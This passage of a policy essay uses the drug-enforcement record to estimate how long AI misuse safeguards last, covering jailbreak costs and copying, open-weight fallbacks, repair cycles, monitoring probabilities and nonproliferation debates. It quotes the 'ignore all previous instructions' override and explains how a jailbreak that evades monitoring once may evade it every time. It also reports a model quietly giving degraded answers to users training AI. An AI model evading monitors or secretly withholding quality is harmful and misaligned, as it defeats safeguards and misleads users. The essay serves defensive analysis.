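Companies could produce much better figures from records they already have. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) examines 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, and sorts them by the techniques the attackers used. If Anthropic tracked what happened after each ban, it could count how many people returned and how soon, as Vu and colleagues did for the 48 booters that the FBI seized. It would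 still miss anyone who had switched to an open-weight model, unless another company or the police later came across them.

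## How far the drug record carries over to AI

Until AI companies publish such figures, anyone who wants to predict how long a safeguard will last has to use evidence from fields with better records. The argument from drug enforcement is roughly that people who misuse AI will recover from new safeguards because they are in the same position as drug traffickers. On this argument, traffickers usually recovered from new defenses because they had steady profits, could tell when they failed, had a fallback route and copied each other's methods, while the authorities responded slowly.

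Even if these premises are all correct, we can infer little from them about how long recovery takes. The lags in the drug record ranged from a few days, in ElBahrawy and colleagues' data on cryptomarkets, to about ten years, for the spread of semi-submersibles. The premises also fit a fraudster much better than someone who wants to release a pathogen.

| Premise | Does AI misuse match? | Effect on the lag |
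|---|---|---|
| Adversaries are repeat players with steady profits | Yes for most criminals, unknown for would-be mass killers | Longer for people with little money or experience |
| They can see when they fail | Yes for hacking, only partly for biology | Shorter for hacking, longer for biology |
| A fallback exists | Yes, but it arrives late and is then cheap | Sets a maximum |
| Workarounds spread | Yes, and faster when the workaround is text | Shorter |
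| Defenders repair slowly | Often not, if a company runs the model itself | Each workaround works for less time |

### Profits, feedback and fallbacks

Scam centers and extortion groups are the closest match to traffickers. They have a steady income, so they can pay for new accounts, and they learn from each attempt. Someone planning a single mass-casualty attack has no such income and only one attempt. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025), which describes how a company could argue that its safeguards keep risk low, assumes a novice with less than $30,000. In Cave and Reuter's formula, that person's experience is zero, so the lag should be longer, unless the novice can use a jailbreak that somebody else found. There is no track record to check this against, and the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism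 Event* relies on predictions and hypothetical scenarios.

A jailbreaker sees a refusal within seconds and can try again, while a smuggler may never learn why a load disappeared. Companies can hide that a safeguard was triggered, but their honest customers object. Anthropic's Fable 5, for example, at first gave worse answers to people who wanted help training advanced language models, without telling them. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*, critics complained that this made it hard to trust any of Anthropic's releases, and the company quickly agreed to tell users when it moved them to a weaker model.

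How easily adversaries can check a model's answer also depends on the task. A hacker can run attack code to see whether it works, but a novice who gets an answer about a pathogen can't tell whether it is correct without laboratory work. A model that answers wrongly may therefore delay the novice longer than one that refuses.

People who misuse AI can fall back on open-weight models, much as cocaine smugglers could fall back on a land route. In SOAR, the land route was always available but cost six times as much to use as an air route. Open-weight models become available later than comparable models with safeguards, but then cost less to use. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the open-weight GLM-5.2 got as far through a simulated attack on a corporate network as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier.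 A run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.5.

Several groups have now measured the gap more broadly than the single comparison that Lawfare cited:

| Source | What it compared | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Cyber abilities, mid-2026 | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |
| Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* | Cyber abilities, October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
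| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 tests of various abilities | 8–10 months on private tests, 4–6 on public ones |

The larger gap on private tests may mean that developers of open models have tuned them to the public tests. UK AISI also warns that its figures do not predict whether open models will match Mythos Preview's recent jump in hacking ability, and do not cover other fields, such as biology. Open models have kept advancing, however. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, found that the open-weight Kimi K3 completed the same simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. Only four publicly released closed models had done so in NIST's earlier tests. The simulated network had no active defenders, so a real one should be harder to attack.

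### Copying a workaround

Smugglers who wanted a semi-submersible had to pay for a whole vessel, even if others had already built one. Once someone has found a jailbreak, everyone else can just copy it. FAR.AI estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for the best-guarded models would cost more than $14,000. If 1,000 people split a cost of $14,000, each would pay $14, which is less than the $58 one person would need to break the weakest model in the same test.

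Williams-King, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?*, argue from computer security that defenders cannot stay ahead if new attacks take far fewer resources than new defenses. They recommend investing heavily in new kinds of defense before attacks appear. Easy copying makes the imbalance worse because it spreads the effort of finding each attack across many attackers.

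However, copying a jailbreak also exposes it to detection. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it paid for reports of universal jailbreaks and hired outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for them. The hypothetical company in Clymer and colleagues' argument goes further and buys any jailbreak that a novice could afford on the black market. A publicly posted jailbreak may therefore reach thousands of people and stop working within days, whereas one that a small group keeps secret may last much longer but help only that group. Smugglers faced less of this trade-off, because a seizure removed one vessel but left the design usable.

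Proposed severity scales for jailbreaks consider how easily other people could obtain them. CNAS would rate a jailbreak partly by its "diffusion," which ranges from a technique limited to a single sophisticated team to a ready-made prompt that anyone can find. On Anthropic's draft scale, a technique scores zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work or if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential.

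Some workarounds are harder to copy. Every attacker needs access to the model, and a stolen key stops working for all its buyers when the company cancels it. An attack that requires expert judgment at each step may spread more slowly than text, as boatbuilding skills do.

### Repairing from the center

Coast guards never see most of the boats they are looking for, whereas an AI company processes every request to the models it runs and can protect all those models at once with a new classifier. The company can also cut off all access to a model by suspending it, as Anthropic did with Fable 5.

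Repairs can be quick, but they aren't always. The classifier that ended Fable 5's suspension took at most 18 to 21 days. OpenAI says it fixed flaws in ChatGPT Agent within one business day of a report from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, although those flaws let an attacker hijack somebody else's agent and did not concern misuse safeguards. Williams-King and colleagues report that telling OpenAI's leading models to ignore all previous instructions worked for 22 months, from September 2022 to July 2024. The trick was simple and public, but it overrode instructions that developers had written for the model, and not necessarily its trained refusals.

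A company also has to notice a workaround before fixing it, so a secret jailbreak that someone uses sparingly may keep working for months.

Repairs can also inconvenience legitimate customers. Anthropic blocks some probably harmless requests as a "safety margin", and it made that margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. If engineers widen the margin after each new jailbreak, more of customers' harmless requests will be blocked each time.

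### Volume crime and a single attack

A cocaine business can lose a fifth of its loads and still prosper, because sales of the rest cover the losses. Similarly, a safeguard that stopped a fifth of AI-written scams would do little to end the scam trade, while one that stopped 99 percent would be a great success. Against biological weapons, 99 percent may be far too low. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's Johannes Heidecke as saying that even one-in-100,000 performance would not be enough and that the company needs "near perfection."

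But an attacker who needs only one success may still find it hard to achieve. A trafficking organization can treat a lost boat as an expense and send another, while a lone attacker may go to prison after one mistake. *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AI*, from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, proposes a defense that exploits this vulnerability. It assumes that a would-be bioterrorist without expert knowledge needs at least hundreds of answers. By comparison, keeping cybercrime damage below $100 million might only require limiting harmful requests to a total of less than about 100,000.

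In a simplified example, the attacker needs 100 answers and monitoring has only a 5 percent chance of catching each request. The chance of catching the attacker at least once is still 99.4 percent (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰). The company checks customers' passports, so a banned user can't easily return, and it refers suspects to the FBI. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* reports a similar conclusion from OpenAI, that building a weapon would probably take weeks or months of repeated questions.

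The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If ten answers were enough, the same monitoring would catch the attacker only 40 percent of the time. If 200 people tried and each needed 100 answers, there would be about a 70 percent chance that at least one got through. Redwood Research suggests that when more than three FBI investigations are open at once, the company should close the service or make its monitoring much more reliable.

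The calculation also assumes that each request has an independent chance of being caught. But a jailbreak that evades the monitoring once may evade it every time, so making 100 requests may carry little more risk than making one. Redwood Research proposes making repeated evasion harder by using several different monitoring models and having human experts audit the most suspicious requests.

### An illustrative repair cycle

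The same defense can affect the two kinds of adversary very differently. Suppose a new workaround appears 30 days after each fix, everyone who wants it gets it at once, and the company takes 5 days to block it. Adversaries can then get around the defense for 5 days in every 35, or about 14 percent of the time.

A scam center that needs the model every day loses 86 percent of its working time, unless it can save work for the open days. Marijuana smugglers apparently did something similar during Hat Trick II by keeping their stock at home. Someone who needs the model for only one afternoon can wait for an open day, which takes an average of 13 days from a random starting day and never more than 30.

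In general, if W is the number of days from a repair to the next workaround and R is the number of days a repair takes:

share of time open = R / (W + R)

average wait = W² / (2(W + R))

The second formula multiplies the chance of arriving while the defense is closed, W / (W + R), by the average remaining wait, W / 2.

| Time to next workaround | Time to repair | Share of time open | Average wait |
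|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 5 days | 14% | 13 days |
| 30 days | 1 day | 3% | 15 days |
| 30 days | 21 days | 41% | 9 days |
| 180 days | 5 days | 3% | 88 days |
| 6 hours | 5 days | 95% | 9 minutes |

Cutting the repair time from five days to one reduces the remaining open time by more than three quarters, but it delays the patient attacker by less than two days. To delay that attacker much longer, the company has to make workarounds harder to find. The last row shows what would happen if criminals always worked as fast as the testers who broke GPT-5.5's safeguards in six hours.

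Waiting is a bigger obstacle when the job is long. Someone who needs 21 days of access has to use five openings. If the model is released with a fresh safeguard, this person finishes on day 171 after release instead of day 21. They also need a new jailbreak for each opening, which gives the company more chances to catch them.

Clymer and colleagues simulate a similar race. In their example, a universal jailbreak suddenly defeats all the safeguards, but the risk takes three months to exceed the company's limit because novices need time to make progress, so a company that responds within one month acts in time. They acknowledge that the one-month figure is arbitrary, and that the argument fails if someone can cause great harm within days or with a few requests. They also assume that the jailbreak does not change how many people try or when they start. That assumption would be wrong if attackers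 had been waiting for a jailbreak, because they would all start at once and might have finished their other preparations.

The cycle stops mattering when an open-weight model offers the same ability. Suppose this happens on day 180, near the middle of the measured gaps. Adversaries will have been able to get past the company's defense for 25 days by then, and they have the ability every day afterward. Over the first year they have it for 210 of 365 days, or 58 percent. Instant repairs would lower that only to 51 percent. The person who needed 21 days of access would finish nine days before the open-weight model arrived, so for long jobs even a safeguard that is sometimes bypassed can delay an attacker nearly as long as a perfect one.

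### How much time is enough?

*Securing AI Through Defense in Depth* (2025), by the US policy group ARI, argues that defenders should make attacks too difficult, expensive or risky to be worth trying, since they cannot make them impossible. It calculates that five layers of defense that each stop 90 percent of attacks would together let through 0.001 percent, if the layers fail independently. At that rate, the 198,000 attempts on Anthropic's classifiers would have produced about two successes. But the layers may share weaknesses, so more attacks could get through.

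This approach can work with a short lag. In the hypothetical cycle, 30 days of protection followed by a five-day repair would disrupt most scams. But it works only if adversaries care about costs and have no cheaper fallback. ARI concedes that layered defenses do not raise the risk of punishment. In Peru, that risk seems to have mattered most, since pilots kept flying when fighters intercepted them but seldom fired. Identity checks and prosecution would add that risk for criminals who fear prison, but would do little to deter someone who expects to die in the attack.

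In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner asks for more time, not permanent protection. She separates policies aimed at the most advanced models from policies aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice hack a power grid. The most advanced models keep getting more expensive to build, while any fixed ability rapidly gets cheaper. She compares the falling cost to a nuclear weapon needing less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land.

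Toner calls the time between when people can clearly foresee a dangerous ability and when it becomes widely available an "adaptation buffer." The buffer may begin before any model has the ability. She wants governments and companies to use this time to prepare, for example by securing infrastructure, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and stockpiling protective equipment. She also supports delaying open releases to lengthen the buffer.

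This strategy can succeed only if the buffer lasts longer than the preparations take. Toner wrote that an ability often moves from a world-class computing cluster to a gaming laptop in a couple of years. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading models within a year. A software company can fix many flaws in that time, but a universal flu vaccine, another of Toner's examples, would probably take far longer.

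Publishing a fix can also help attackers find the flaw. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Firefox's developers had published the fixes but not yet delivered them to users. Defenders therefore have to get fixes installed before the buffer ends and soon after publishing them. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short to prevent catastrophic attacks, but still considers it a better focus than trying to restrict access indefinitely.

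She was responding to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), which proposes ways to keep the most dangerous AI abilities away from terrorists. It recommends tracking advanced AI chips as governments track enriched uranium, protecting model parameters from theft, and checking customers' identities before giving them access to hazardous knowledge. It also recommends that countries ban the release of open-weight models that match expert virologists, because nobody can recall a model once people have copied it.

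For those abilities, their strategy works only if the lag never ends. The history of precursor controls is somewhat encouraging because controls are easier to enforce when there are few suppliers. Only nine factories made ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, and few companies can make the most advanced AI chips. Cunningham's team found little or no recovery five to eight years after the sodium permanganate rule, although other researchers doubt that the rule was the cause.

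But an illegal drug maker needs about the same amount of a given precursor every year, whereas Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance falls about 13-fold a year. If the number of chips needed fell as fast, an adversary would need only 1/169 as many after two years. Chip controls would still slow the development of more advanced models, which Toner considers a more realistic use for them.

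The ban on open release would also need the cooperation of every country able to build such a model. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think it implausible that companies can protect their secrets from a superpower, so a rival state might learn to build such a model and one of its developers might publish it. But they also argue that rivals share an interest in keeping such weapons from terrorists, and point out that Washington has worked with Moscow and Beijing before to control weapons of mass destruction.

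In practice the two sides overlap. Toner is open to all three kinds of control as part of a broader strategy, and finds that many advocates of nonproliferation want a delay of only a year or two. The two sides disagree mainly about whether society can prepare for a given threat before the ability spreads. For hacking, open-weight models are only months behind, so permanent restriction looks unrealistic and fixing software faster matters more. The case for lasting control is stronger for biological weapons, because defenses such as vaccines take longer to build and a single attack could kill a great many people.
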